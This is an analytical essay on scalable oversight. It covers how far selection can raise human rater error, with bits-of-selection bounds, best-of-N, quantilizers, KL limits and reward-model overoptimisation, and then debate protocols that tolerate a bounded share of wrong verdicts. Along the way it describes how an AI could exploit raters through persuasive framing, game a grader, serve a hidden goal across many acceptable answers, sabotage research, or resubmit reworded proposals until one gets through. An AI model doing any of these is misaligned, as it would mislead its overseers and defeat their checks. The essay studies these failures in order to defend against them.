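Christiano's own reservation was that the remedies for people looked quite different from those for machine-learning systems. An engineer can retrain a classifier on thousands of images that fooled it, but no rater would work through that many examples. A designer can instead give people more time, or ask them the same question in many randomly varied forms so that no particular wording decides the answer. Christiano had suggested such variation in 2016, along with treating a person's strong reaction to a thought experiment as one piece of evidence among several. These measures should work well against a trick that depends on exact phrasing, but less well against a bad argument that stays convincing however it is worded.

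### How strong an adversary to assume

In a 2016 exchange with Christiano, Dai said he hoped that controlling AI would not literally require robustness to adversarial inputs, because he did not see how anyone could achieve it. Christiano replied that it depends on the adversary. He would be satisfied with a system that could withstand adversaries no smarter than the best AI anyone could build with the available computing power, because a much stronger adversary could always win some other way, such as by breaking into the building.

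Dai doubted that this made the problem easier. He knew of two ways to secure a computer system. One is to prove mathematically that it is secure, but that would require a formal definition of "no smarter than the best available AI", which nobody has. The other is to find the weaknesses before the adversary does and fix them, which seemed hopeless against an adversary even slightly smarter than the testers.

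Christiano thought the only serious candidate solution was adversarial training, in which a red team (a group that plays the attacker) looks for inputs that cause failures and the system then trains on them. Dai objected that any red team's abilities lead it to particular kinds of weakness, while another AI built with the same resources might find others. A human judge also has to tell the red team what counts as a catastrophic failure, and some catastrophic failures will look fine to the judge. Christiano did not claim to have a solution. He wanted a system that behaves well, with high probability, on inputs from any source that is easy enough to sample from, and he hoped to make bad inputs harder to find step by step. He later admitted that his proposal did not use the assumption that the attacker was limited.

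Dai's objection seems right about guarantees, since a failed search gives only a lower bound on worst-case error, but it is less decisive about whether testing is worthwhile. Testers can choose questions whose answers they already know, interview raters afterwards, change the interface and search with their own AI models. A presenter in training may have none of these advantages, although it may receive far more verdicts than any testing team could collect. Testers can therefore sometimes stay ahead of a presenter that writes more persuasively than they do, but they can't show that they are ahead of every presenter.

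### Why an unrestricted worst case is uninformative

Defenders of typical error rates have a more basic objection, that some inputs would make any rater fail. Examples include a threat to the rater's family, a convincing forged message from their manager, and a document too long for anyone to read. They argue that if F, the set of possible presentations, includes such inputs, worst-case error may be close to 100% for everyone, which makes it useless for comparing raters.

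Some defenders of the worst-case view accept this about a sufficiently powerful AI. Yudkowsky compares people facing a superintelligence to someone in the thirteenth century who sees the design of an air conditioner and still can't understand why the air comes out cold. A superintelligence might not beat a person at noughts and crosses, but he expects it to win when the domain is the human mind, which is complicated and poorly understood. He writes that "the human operators are not secure systems" and takes this as a reason not to rely on them at all. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a LessWrong post, quotes related advice to avoid building a superintelligent adversary rather than count on defeating one.

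A designer who still wants to use human verdicts has to restrict the worst case. The designer could narrow F by banning threats, false statements and very long documents. This removes the crudest attacks, but someone has to enforce the rules, and true statements can still mislead. For example, all five payroll wordings mention the deletion. The designer could also apply the standard only where it matters most. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) distinguish low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and the goal is good average performance, from high-stakes settings, where avoiding the worst failures is important. This distinction shows where the standard matters, but a worst case of 100% is as uninformative in a high-stakes setting as in a low-stakes one.

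Restricting the search works better, and Christiano's measure of difficulty shows how. Suppose that selection can change the normal mix of presentations but can't make any presentation more than 2ᴮ times as common as before. B is then the number of bits of selection, and the error rate can't rise by more than the same factor:

error after selection ≤ 2ᴮ · average-case error

This is a version of the search-limited worst case that counts bits of selection instead of draws. In the payroll example, the highest error that each amount of selection could cause is:

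| Bits of selection | Largest increase in any wording's share | Highest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 7.6% |
| 1 | 2 times | 12% |
| 2 | 4 times | 20% |
| 3 | 8 times | 33% |
| 4 | 16 times | 58% |
| 5 | 32 times | 70% |

Unlike the unrestricted maximum, these figures can differ between groups of raters and between interfaces, so a designer can use them to choose raters and an interface. They also make average-case measurements relevant to the worst case. If raters' average error were one in a million, ten bits of selection could raise it to at most about one in a thousand, but with twenty bits the formula would no longer give a useful limit. The dispute is then largely about how many bits of selection an AI applies to its presentations, which its developers can partly control.

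## The case for limiting how hard the AI searches for a presentation

If the amount of selection determines how far rater error can rise, a designer can limit selection instead of improving the raters. On this view, average-case measurements remain useful as long as the AI's presentations stay close enough to the ones the designer tested. Whether this works depends on how fast error grows with search and on what the limit restricts.

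### How search raises error

Suppose first that a presentation either misleads badly or does no harm. A share p of presentations mislead raters and also win more approval than any of the rest. In best-of-N selection, the AI produces N candidates and uses the one that scores highest, so it uses a misleading one whenever at least one turns up:

chance of a misleading choice = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p is 0.1%, the chance is 1% with ten candidates, 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. The chance grows almost in proportion to the number of candidates at first, and levels off only once it is already large.

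Most wordings probably shift opinion only slightly. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer the better option under an average wording, and that support for the worse option is normally distributed across wordings with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. An AI optimizing for the worse option keeps the wording that gains it the most support.

| Wordings tried | Expected gain for the worse option | Resulting split, better against worse |
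|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 60–40 |
| 10 | 8 points | 52–48 |
| 100 | 13 points | 47–53 |
| 1,000 | 16 points | 44–56 |
| 10,000 | 19 points | 41–59 |

Trying about 30 wordings is enough to produce an even vote. After that, each tenfold increase in search adds only about three points. In the 2022 framing project, switching between opposed wordings shifted responses by an average of 26 points, or 13 points either side of the middle. Someone who knows the psychology can therefore get roughly the same shift in one attempt as blind search gets in 100.

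These calculations assume that the versions are independent. A model that writes 1,000 versions of a proposal usually produces many near-copies, and if the effects of any two versions have a correlation of 0.5, the best of 1,000 gains about 11 points instead of 16. The calculations also assume that the AI can tell which wording works best. If its scores for the versions correlate at only 0.5 with real approval, the 16-point gain halves to about 8.

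The assumption that effects follow a normal curve matters even more, because the best of 1,000 wordings comes from the far end of the curve, where a designer has the least data. If no wording can move opinion by more than 10 points, searching can't move it further. But if effects follow an exponential curve with the same standard deviation, large effects are much more common. The best of 1,000 then moves opinion by about 32 points, and the split becomes 28–72.

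Finally, the example keeps the options fixed, so every point of approval gained comes from presentation. Real candidates often differ in substance too, and approval partly depends on merit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for this case, in which the gain from selection is split between merit and noise (here, presentation) in proportion to their variances. If merit and presentation each move approval with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 1,000 candidates gains 23 points of approval, half from better substance and half from better presentation. As long as the noise is normal or tightly bounded, more search keeps improving the substance, but by less than the rise in approval suggests.

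### A limit on every presentation

The earlier limit on bits of selection has a one-line proof. Let Q be the distribution of presentations after selection, and suppose that none is more than k = 2ᴮ times likelier under Q than under P, the distribution on which the designer measured average error. Then:

error after selection = Σ Q(f) · e(f) ≤ Σ k · P(f) · e(f) = k · average-case error

The designer needs only a measured error rate and a reliable value for k, not a theory of persuasion, because the proof doesn't depend on which wordings mislead raters or why.

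Best-of-N selection has k = N. The AI can use a presentation only if it appears among the N draws, and the probability of that is at most N times the probability that it appears in a single draw. A designer can therefore find a safe N by dividing the error budget by the measured error rate. With a budget of 10% and a measured rate of 0.1%, the AI may choose among 100 candidates. With the payroll raters' rate of 7.6%, even two candidates give a bound of 15.2%, which exceeds the budget. The exact error rate would exceed it too, because an agent that kept the more misleading of two wordings would raise the error to 11.5%.

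Jessica Taylor proposed another way to limit selection in 2016. A quantilizer starts with a probability distribution over possible actions, ranks the actions by score, and picks at random from the top share q, keeping their original relative probabilities. The starting distribution might weight actions by how likely a person would be to take them, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains in its announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer that uses the top 10% makes no action more than ten times as likely as before, so its expected harm is at most ten times that of the starting distribution. In general, the limit is 1/q times.

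A quantilizer gets the highest expected score of any policy that gives no action more than 1/q times its original probability, because it gives the top-scoring actions exactly that much and the others zero.

A company could approximate a quantilizer by generating 1,000 wordings and using a random one from the 100 that score highest. That gives k = 10, whereas using the single best would give k = 1,000. For the same k, a quantilizer gains more than best-of-N. In the graded example, choosing randomly from the top 1% gains 13.3 points, compared with 12.5 for the best of 100. This helps only if the score reflects merit. If the payroll agent always recommends the harmful fix, using the best of ten wordings gives an error rate of 32%, while choosing randomly from the top tenth gives 39%.

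*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out when the guarantee holds. It splits performance into an explicit reward, which the system has access to, and an implicit one, which it doesn't. If the implicit reward has an upper limit, a quantilizer offers the best guarantee. If it has only a lower limit, either pure imitation of the demonstrations or full optimisation does better, and if it has neither, only imitation has any guarantee. The upper limit matters because large hidden benefits could otherwise cancel large hidden harms in the average, and selection might keep the harms while losing the benefits. Rater error meets this condition because an error rate can't fall below zero.

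Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments whose reward differed from the real goal. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and the system trained purely on that reward learned to lean until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than full optimisation in all three. One quantilizer also clearly beat imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car out of a valley and at video pinball, which was the only task of the three with a theoretical guarantee.

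### A limit on the average

Developers who use RLHF usually restrict something else. The penalty that keeps a trained model close to the original acts on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ Q(f) · ln(Q(f) / P(f))

A limit on k restricts the ratio Q(f)/P(f) for every presentation, while a KL limit restricts only the average of its logarithm. Under a KL limit, an AI can therefore make a few presentations vastly more common if it changes the rest only slightly. Suppose again that 0.1% of presentations mislead. Raising their share to 22% adds about 1.2 nats to the KL divergence (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the slightly reduced share of everything else subtracts 0.2, for a total of about one nat.

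| Limit | Highest misleading share if it applies to the average | Highest misleading share if it applies to every presentation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 3.7% | 0.11% |
| 1 nat | 22% | 0.27% |
| 3 nats | 53% | 2.0% |
| 6 nats | 91% | 40% |

Best-of-N has a KL of ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 nats for 1,000 candidates. Selecting from that many candidates raises the share of a given kind of output from 0.1% to 63%, but another policy with the same KL could raise it to about 90%. Gao and colleagues noticed the same weakness in KL as a measure. Very small, well-targeted changes can substantially alter a model's behaviour while adding little KL, and other changes increase KL without affecting the reward.

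An average limit works much better against small, graded effects. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, selection within K nats can raise the expected reward by at most σ√(2K). The same bound applies to any normally distributed quantity, including the persuasive effect of a wording. With a standard deviation of 5 points, one nat can raise approval by at most about 7 points, and 5.9 nats by at most about 17, barely more than the 16 that best-of-1,000 achieves. A KL limit is therefore a reasonable safeguard if persuasion is the sum of many small effects, but a poor one if a few rare wordings are extremely persuasive, and a designer rarely knows in advance which is the case.

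Other measures fall between the two. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proposes a selection method that penalises the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which squares the ratios and so counts large ones more heavily. If that divergence were limited to 1, a 0.1% share could rise to at most 3.3%.

### What happens when a model over-optimises a reward

Reward models made limits on selection a practical concern. Since a reward model only approximates its raters' judgments, a language model can score higher without pleasing the raters any more. To measure this cheaply, Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they selected answers using the smaller models and checked those answers with the gold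 model.

The gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-N, it followed a simple curve:

gold score = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

α describes the early benefit of selection, and β describes how quickly that benefit wears off. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to data from up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance.

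With reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and fell in a similar way, but only over a much larger range of KL, so a KL figure from one method is a poor guide to another. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although this result may depend on the training settings. Under the variance formula, normal or tightly bounded noise could never make the gold score fall, so the fall must have had another cause, such as noise with heavier tails.

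Removing the separate reward model does not prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation either, and may have made it worse.

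Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more data, but Aouad and colleagues did. Using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, they found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL limit. This suggests setting the limit near the logarithm of the amount of data. A lower limit leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a higher one risks over-optimisation. Under this rule, raising the limit by one nat requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons, and doubling the gain would require raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power.

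In all these experiments, a model stood in for the raters, and its verdicts counted as correct by definition. The experiments therefore measure how selection exploits differences between a reward model and its raters, but not how it exploits the raters' own errors. Aouad and colleagues allowed for noisy labels, but the noise was random. If thousands of raters share a weakness for confident answers, the reward model will learn that weakness more precisely from more comparisons, and a KL limit that grows with the data will let the AI exploit it more.

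### Whether to build a searcher at all

Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued in 2022 that designers should avoid setting an agent against its grader at all. If an agent's only aim is to find plans that a grader rates highly, it has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader, whatever the grader is supposed to measure. Replacing human values with a simple goal, such as making diamonds, does not help, because the agent would still look for plans that seem to the grader to produce diamonds. Turner and Baker compare a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about his mother rating him as hard-working. The two behave alike when young, but as the second child grows cleverer, he finds more ways to earn the rating without doing the work.

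Turner and Baker argue that judging a plan stops being easier than inventing one when the inventor knows how the grader works and designs plans to exploit it. They are answering the common reply that the grader should be able to keep up because judging is easier. They prefer agents that care about the work itself, because such agents have no reason to search for the grader's mistakes.

The argument supports limits on search more than it may appear to. Picking the best-looking of several plans favours plans whose ratings are too high, and this effect, the optimizer's curse, grows with the number of plans. Turner and Baker accept that it is mild for a person choosing between three research projects and severe for a machine comparing every possible plan. They are still doubtful about quantilizers, because someone has to choose the starting distribution and the threshold. Their own alternative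 also has a gap, because they exempt graders used in training from their criticism even though training on human verdicts also selects for whatever raters approve of. Nobody can yet reliably confirm that a trained agent cares about the work instead of the rating.

### Restricting what the AI may decide and what it may know

A designer can also limit the AI's discretion or its information. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) analyses both in a model of medical treatment. Treating a patient is worth +1 if it helps and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving them untreated is worth 0. The designer knows what share of a group would benefit but not which patients. An AI chooses whom to treat, and it might be trying to maximise the designer's payoff or to minimise it.

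Suppose that 4/9 of a group of patients would benefit from a treatment, and the designer gives the AI unrestricted information and lets it treat exactly 4/9 of the group. A helpful AI treats everyone who would benefit, for an average payoff of +4/9, while a hostile one treats only people who would not, for −4/9. Allowing fewer treatments shrinks both the possible gain and the possible loss. Fudenberg and Liang prove that, with unrestricted information, each additional unit of best-case gain adds one unit of worst-case loss.

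Limiting the information the AI sees improves this tradeoff. Suppose the AI sees only data that can show that a patient is certain to benefit, but can never show that a patient's chance of benefiting is below 1/3. If the AI may treat 1/6 of the group, the best case is +1/6 and the worst is −1/18, a ratio of three to one. The restriction is designed so that, when treatment is unlikely to help, the AI keeps the information that identifies who would benefit and loses some of the information that identifies who would be harmed. Fudenberg and Liang also find that delegation is most worthwhile in groups where the cases for and against treatment are closest to even.

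Their model has no raters or wordings, but it carries over fairly naturally if approval takes the place of treatment. Limiting how many proposals an agent may get approved would make it less useful as well as less able to do harm. It may be better to withhold information that mainly helps the agent persuade, such as who will review a proposal and how that person voted before, while leaving it everything it needs to find a good fix. The model idealises the problem by assuming that the designer can set exactly how informative the data are, that the AI is either wholly helpful or wholly hostile, and that each decision happens only once.

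### Keeping the remaining choices random

Limiting selection still leaves the AI some choice, which it might use for its own purposes. *Unexploitable search*, a 2025 post from UK AISI, considers tasks with many acceptable answers. An AI asked which experiments to run could give sound advice while consistently leaving out whatever its users have overlooked. Each answer would score highly, but together they would serve a hidden goal. An agent could similarly choose among equally accurate and equally popular descriptions to nudge its readers in one direction over many decisions.

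The proposed remedy is to make the AI choose at random among good answers. If randomness were rewarded directly, a programming model could earn the reward by changing variable names while keeping the same security hole in every version. The post instead suggests a game between two AI players. Bob secretly picks a test that labels some outputs "evil", and Alice, who can't see the test, produces an output. Alice wins if the test doesn't flag her output. If the test flags it, Bob wins only if he can produce an output that scores similarly and isn't flagged. Alice takes a risk if she favours any particular kind of answer, because Bob can pick a test that flags it.

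With unlimited computing power, Alice's best strategy is to choose uniformly among all high-scoring outputs. If every bad output has a good one near it with a similar score, at least half of the outputs she chooses will be good. This guarantee is weak, and the post limits it to settings where no single failure is catastrophic. The post leaves open how well the game works for players with limited computing power.

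One reader objected that Bob could push an honest Alice into being harmful half the time by reversing any test for harm so that it flagged harmless outputs. The reply was that harmless outputs should greatly outnumber harmful ones, so a spread-out choice would still be mostly harmless. The reader answered that this relies on the ideal solution the game was supposed to replace. He preferred a KL penalty for departing from what a capable person would have written next. This penalty discourages strange outputs directly, but it requires people who can do the task, and the post is about AI systems that may be better at research than people are.

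### Search that a limit can miss

Critics of this approach point out that training is also a search. Suppose the payroll company measures its raters, allows the agent to choose the best of ten wordings, and then trains it on approval. In the earlier example, one round of training raised the use of the most misleading wording from 5% to 46%. Best-of-ten would then select that wording more than 99% of the time, compared with 40% before training. When a system goes through several stages of selection, the factors by which each stage can raise a wording's probability multiply, so a tenfold limit on the last stage does little to limit the total increase.

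The company can address this by measuring the error again after training and applying the limit to the new figure. In this case, it would find an average error of 35%, which would leave no room for further selection. It would also have to avoid adjusting the training until the figure looked better, because that would be another search. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* notes that laboratories are unlikely to abandon an expensive system over one failed check and will probably adjust it and try again, which gives the system more chances to pass by exploiting the check. Approvals have the same problem on a smaller scale. If an agent can reword and resubmit a refused proposal, and each version has an independent 5% chance of being wrongly approved, the chance that at least one of five versions gets through is 23%.

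The essay suggests periodically resetting the AI to an earlier checkpoint and retraining it under the current overseer. The overseer then only has to avoid falling for the same trick repeatedly. A large difference between the old and new versions of the AI may also reveal a trick that the earlier overseer missed.

Limits can also fail when they apply to each part of a presentation separately. If an agent writes a proposal of 20 sentences and uses the better of two versions of each, k is only 2 for each sentence but may be 2²⁰, or about a million, for the whole proposal. In an extreme case described by Taylor, a trading AI decides each minute whether to buy or sell one share, and the starting distribution gives each option a probability of one half. If another computer records the choices as ones and zeros and later runs them as a program, the AI could write any program without making any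 choice more than twice as likely as it was under that distribution. The limit therefore has to cover everything that can affect a verdict, which in a long conversation means the whole conversation.

Adaptive search is harder to deal with, because the rule that N candidates give k = N holds only when the draws are independent. In the earlier example of a proposal with six features, a searcher that learned from each result needed only 60 trials, but the true k was a million. The designer can restore the rule by having the AI write all its candidates before it sees any score, and by withholding individual verdicts from it afterwards. The same essay recommends this kind of isolation for any checking system whose output is not needed for training.

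A capable model may also search before it writes, by predicting how a rater would react to various phrasings. From the outside, this looks like a single draw. The bound still holds, because P is whatever the model produces, and a persuasive model will have a high measured error rate. But the measurement is useful only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in deployment.

### What a limit costs

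Limits on search also give up some performance. Gao and colleagues found that moderate selection improved the gold score, so a company that allowed no selection would produce worse answers than its competitors. Having an AI only imitate people is among the safest options, but it limits the AI to roughly human performance.

Limiting the search lowers quality less than one might expect. With normally distributed scores, the best of ten candidates is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above it, so ten candidates provide nearly half the benefit of 1,000. The loss is greater when a task needs an exceptional answer. If only one answer in 10,000 solves a hard problem, a quantilizer that samples from the top tenth will find it about once in 1,000 attempts. If a separate check can identify correct solutions, as a test suite can for a program, the designer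 could search hard for the solution and limit only the search for ways to describe it.

### Whether the measured distribution is the right one

Every version of the bound depends on P, the distribution the designer measured. If the AI can produce a presentation that never occurs under P, no finite k exists, so there is no guarantee. In practice, the same is true of presentations so rare that the measurements missed them. For example, a company that tested its raters on proposals written by staff could not apply the result to proposals written by a model, even if the two kinds of proposal looked similar.

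MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers depend heavily on the starting distribution, and using human behaviour as that distribution raises problems. A very accurate model of one person might predict almost exactly what they would write, leaving nothing to select from, while a less accurate model would add variety through its mistakes. People also mislead one another, so a distribution copied from them includes sales pitches and propaganda. MIRI adds that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have either very good or very bad consequences.

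A designer can avoid some of this by defining P directly, such as with a template filled in by a fixed, untrained model or a short menu of approved wordings. The designer can then test the raters on exactly what the AI is allowed to show them. If the menu has m wordings that P treats as equally likely, k cannot exceed m, however the AI chooses among them.

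## The case for procedures that tolerate a bounded share of wrong verdicts

A limit on search keeps rater error below the allowed level only if designers can measure the error rate on the material the AI will show. Another approach tries to avoid the need for that measurement. The designer assumes that at most some share ε of human verdicts are wrong, makes no assumption about which ones, and looks for a procedure that reaches the right result wherever the errors fall. Engineers do the same for noisy communication lines. If a transmitter sends every bit five times and the receiver goes by the majority, the message survives up to two errors in each group of five, even if a saboteur picks them, but three errors in one group corrupt it.

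### What the debate safety case assumes about people

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system is safe. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that work, for instance by faking results. The company would train the agent through debate, continue that training while the agent works, and reset its isolated data centre after each run.

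Debate training should keep the share of wrong outputs low, but nobody can tell where the remaining errors will be. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that each error does as much harm as possible, so safety depends on how many bad actions sabotage would require. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per run, one of them bad on average, and sabotage requires ten bad actions in the same run. If errors are independent, the chance of that is about one in ten million. If errors cluster, the chance could be as high as 10%, because ten bad actions in every tenth run also average one per run. A weakness shared by the judges could produce such clusters, since training would not remove errors the judges failed to notice.

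Buhl and colleagues describe debate as a shortcut for an exhaustive process, M, which would write out every possible argument and counterargument and have simulated judges rule on all of them. Running M would be infeasible, so the debaters follow a single path through it. If the judges are systematically wrong, M will be wrong too, and so will a debate that reproduces M perfectly.

Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out, so they need to bound only systematic error. This includes both how far people's judgements differ from reality and how far the model that simulates those people differs from their judgements. To assess people's judgements, they propose trial debates. In mathematics, researchers could compare the verdicts with known answers. In other subjects, they could at least check that verdicts look reasonable and avoid known biases. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that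 results from mathematics may not carry over to other subjects, that people may have undiscovered biases, and that nobody knows what level of systematic error is "low enough".

They also restrict the safety case to questions about AI research that involve no value judgements, where they expect people to be less biased. Buhl, Pfau and Irving later co-wrote *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, whose warning about fuzzy tasks applies to alignment research in particular. The original expectation still seems reasonable for engineering questions with measurable results, but alignment research was one of the safety case's intended uses.

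A footnote in the safety case addresses presentation. Before using a research paper that the agent has written, the company would hold several debates on questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims, and would reject the paper if it failed any of them. Buhl and colleagues concede that these debates might not catch claims that are true but subtly misleading, or a poor choice of framing. Holding more debates would not help much, because each would address the same question. In the payroll example, all five wordings mention the deletion of records, so all five could pass a debate about whether the proposal is true. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) observe in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict still leaves debaters free to choose which true claims to present and how to frame them.

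### Letting one debater overrule some verdicts

As one possible improvement, Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block questions on which they think people are biased. Their co-author Geoffrey Irving worked out a version of this idea in the same month, May 2025, in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*.

Irving models the human as an oracle, H, which returns an answer to any question x, though not always the same answer each time. A large procedure consults H at many points. It would be safe if H made no mistakes, or perhaps only random ones, but H makes too many for that. Irving then assumes a limit on how often H is wrong:

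Pr(H is wrong about x) ≤ ε, when x comes from the distribution μ

Here μ gives the probability of each question. The assumption covers only errors whose locations are unknown, since designers can hopefully handle known weaknesses in other ways.

Next, Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob may choose a set of questions, R, on which he can replace the human's answer with any answer he likes. The set must be small:

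Pr(x is in R) ≤ ε, when x comes from μ

If Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her statement survives an ε-fraction of errors. The rule protects against the human's real mistakes because they are one of the sets of answers Bob could choose to change. If a false statement would win only because of those mistakes, Bob can correct them and defeat it. But Bob can also overrule correct answers, so Alice loses when defending some true statements.

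Bob can't write out his set, because it would need an entry for every possible question. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob once the question under debate is known. The copy, called Cliff, acts as the list:

1. Whenever the procedure is about to consult the human, it asks Cliff whether to overrule the answer.
2. Cliff returns to his saved state after each reply, so his replies can't depend on what he heard before.
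3. A check on random questions from μ confirms that Cliff does not overrule too many. With an ε of 1%, he should overrule about 100 out of 10,000. A Cliff who overruled 2% would reach about 200.
4. Alice and Bob then debate, both able to predict what Cliff will do, and Bob supplies the answer wherever Cliff overrules the human.

Cliff has to work out which answers will matter before the debate starts, and this could be very hard. Irving considered building up the list as the debate moves from one sub-question to the next. However, the human can face the same question in different branches, so there is no simple way to divide Bob's allowance between them.

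The result is also less clear for debaters with limited computing power, since Bob can then choose only sets that he can describe efficiently. It would help Bob if raters' errors were regular and easy to describe, as Yudkowsky assumes. Such errors are easier for an AI to exploit, but also easier for an opponent to list.

### Natural and induced questions

The main difficulty, which Irving raises himself, is that he has not specified the distribution μ. It could be the natural distribution of questions or the induced one that trained debaters produce.

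Suppose a rater could face any of a million questions, all equally common in ordinary work, and answers 10,000 of them wrongly. The natural error rate is 1%. If trained debaters take 90% of their questions from those 10,000, the error rate rises to 90%, although none of the rater's answers has changed. Each of those questions has become 90 times as common, which takes about 6.5 bits of selection.

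With an ε of 1%, either choice of μ causes a problem. If μ is the natural distribution, Bob can overrule all 10,000 wrong answers and so defeat false statements. But he could instead overrule any other 10,000 answers, which may include everything that a true statement depends on. The procedure is therefore safe but may approve very little. If μ is the induced distribution, Bob can overrule only 1% of the answers in actual debates, but the rater gets 90% of them wrong, so false statements can win. Irving therefore concludes that a low error rate on natural questions is not enough for safety.

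Developers can observe the induced distribution by recording the questions that trained debaters ask, but they may not know the natural distribution. The record does not show which answers are wrong, so ε is still an assumption. Further training can also change the questions, so a developer who had checked the old ones would have to check again.

### How large a share to allow for

Wei Dai asked Irving how anyone would set ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify, but many of the questions that matter have no known correct answers to compare with people's answers.

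Irving suggested that spending more, for example on a team of specialists with plenty of time, could in some cases produce more accurate answers. Comparing those answers with ordinary ones would give some idea of ε if μ is known, though he said μ is hard to know. The comparison can find only the errors that time and expertise correct. If specialists correct 2% of raters' answers but make the same mistakes as the raters on another 1%, the measured error rate will be 2% when the true rate is 3%.

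Irving also suggested setting ε by what keeps the AI competitive instead of by what is safe. Developers would raise it until the AI could no longer make progress on a task such as safety research, then lower it a little. He said this "isn't amazing" but expected developers to set several safety parameters this way. It would give a company the most protection it can have while its AI still does useful work, which may not be enough. If raters are wrong about 3% of questions and useful work stops when ε exceeds 2%, the company will settle just below 2% and have no guarantee.

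Dai also asked which claims have an argument that survives an ε-fraction of errors, and offered a pessimistic analogy. Suppose an oracle reveals whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and Alice and Bob are debating one program. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers, so Bob can overrule all of them, and Alice wins only if she can prove her case without the oracle. Dai assumed that Bob chooses which answers to overrule after seeing the question, and asked whether this was right. Irving's reply did not address the analogy, but his procedure does save the copy of Bob after the question arrives.

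The standard is demanding. In the million-question example, an ε of 1% lets Bob overrule 10,000 answers, so an argument that rests on a majority of separate verdicts needs more than 20,000 of them, all favourable, to be safe from him. Claims about large collections are much less vulnerable. If 60% of the verdicts on a million log entries are "harmless", Bob can reduce that figure only to 59%. A natural μ with equal weights therefore suits statistical claims far better than a judgement about one plan.

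Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, thought a single error rate was too crude. Tiredness and haste produce mostly random mistakes, while manipulation produces mistakes in a predictable direction, and an AI will know this as well as people do. He wanted AI systems to study human error and correct for it, but acknowledged that they would already have to be aligned well enough to do that research honestly.

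### Arguments that do not depend on one verdict

Later theory describes more exactly which arguments are fragile. In the debate protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob can either pick one to examine further or show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once.

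Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject support it. Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding a mistake by checking one at random. If she says 50 do, a single mistake reverses the result, so Bob may have to check all 50.

The measure of sensitivity, ρ, comes from query complexity, the study of how many questions a computation needs to ask. Give each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that every set of errors that would reverse the result has a total weight of at least 1. Then:

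ρ = the smallest possible value of Σ tᵢ

With 66 supporting papers, each has a weight of 1/17, and ρ is about 3.9. With 50, each has a weight of 1, and ρ is 50. Bob picks sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ, which gives him at least a 1/ρ chance of finding a false one. If the debate goes through d levels of sub-claims and ρ is never above a set limit, then:

chance of exposing a false claim ≥ (1/ρ)ᵈ

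With a limit of 4 and four levels, this probability is one in 256. About 770 repetitions would expose a false claim with 95% probability, whereas checking everything would take 99⁴ questions, or about 96 million. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol restricted to asking the human questions can do fundamentally better. Their guarantee holds for each individual claim. The earlier protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), which Buhl and colleagues had in mind, covers the same class of problems, but its guarantee holds only on average.

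Li and colleagues assume that human answers are correct, so their proof does not cover mistaken raters. The sensitivity rule should still help with them. Suppose that at every level, 66 of the 99 sub-claims point to the right answer and 33 to the wrong one. In a plain majority vote, errors on 17 of the 66 reverse the result. Under the sensitivity rule, a false answer, like a true one, needs 66 sub-claims in its favour to be sure of winning, which takes 33 errors. People judge only the questions at the lowest level, so their errors have to spread upwards to change the final answer.

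| Levels | Questions at the lowest level | Wrong verdicts that can reverse a majority vote | Wrong verdicts needed under the sensitivity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 17% | 33% |
| 2 | 9,801 | 2.9% | 11% |
| 3 | 970,299 | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| 4 | about 96 million | 0.09% | 1.2% |

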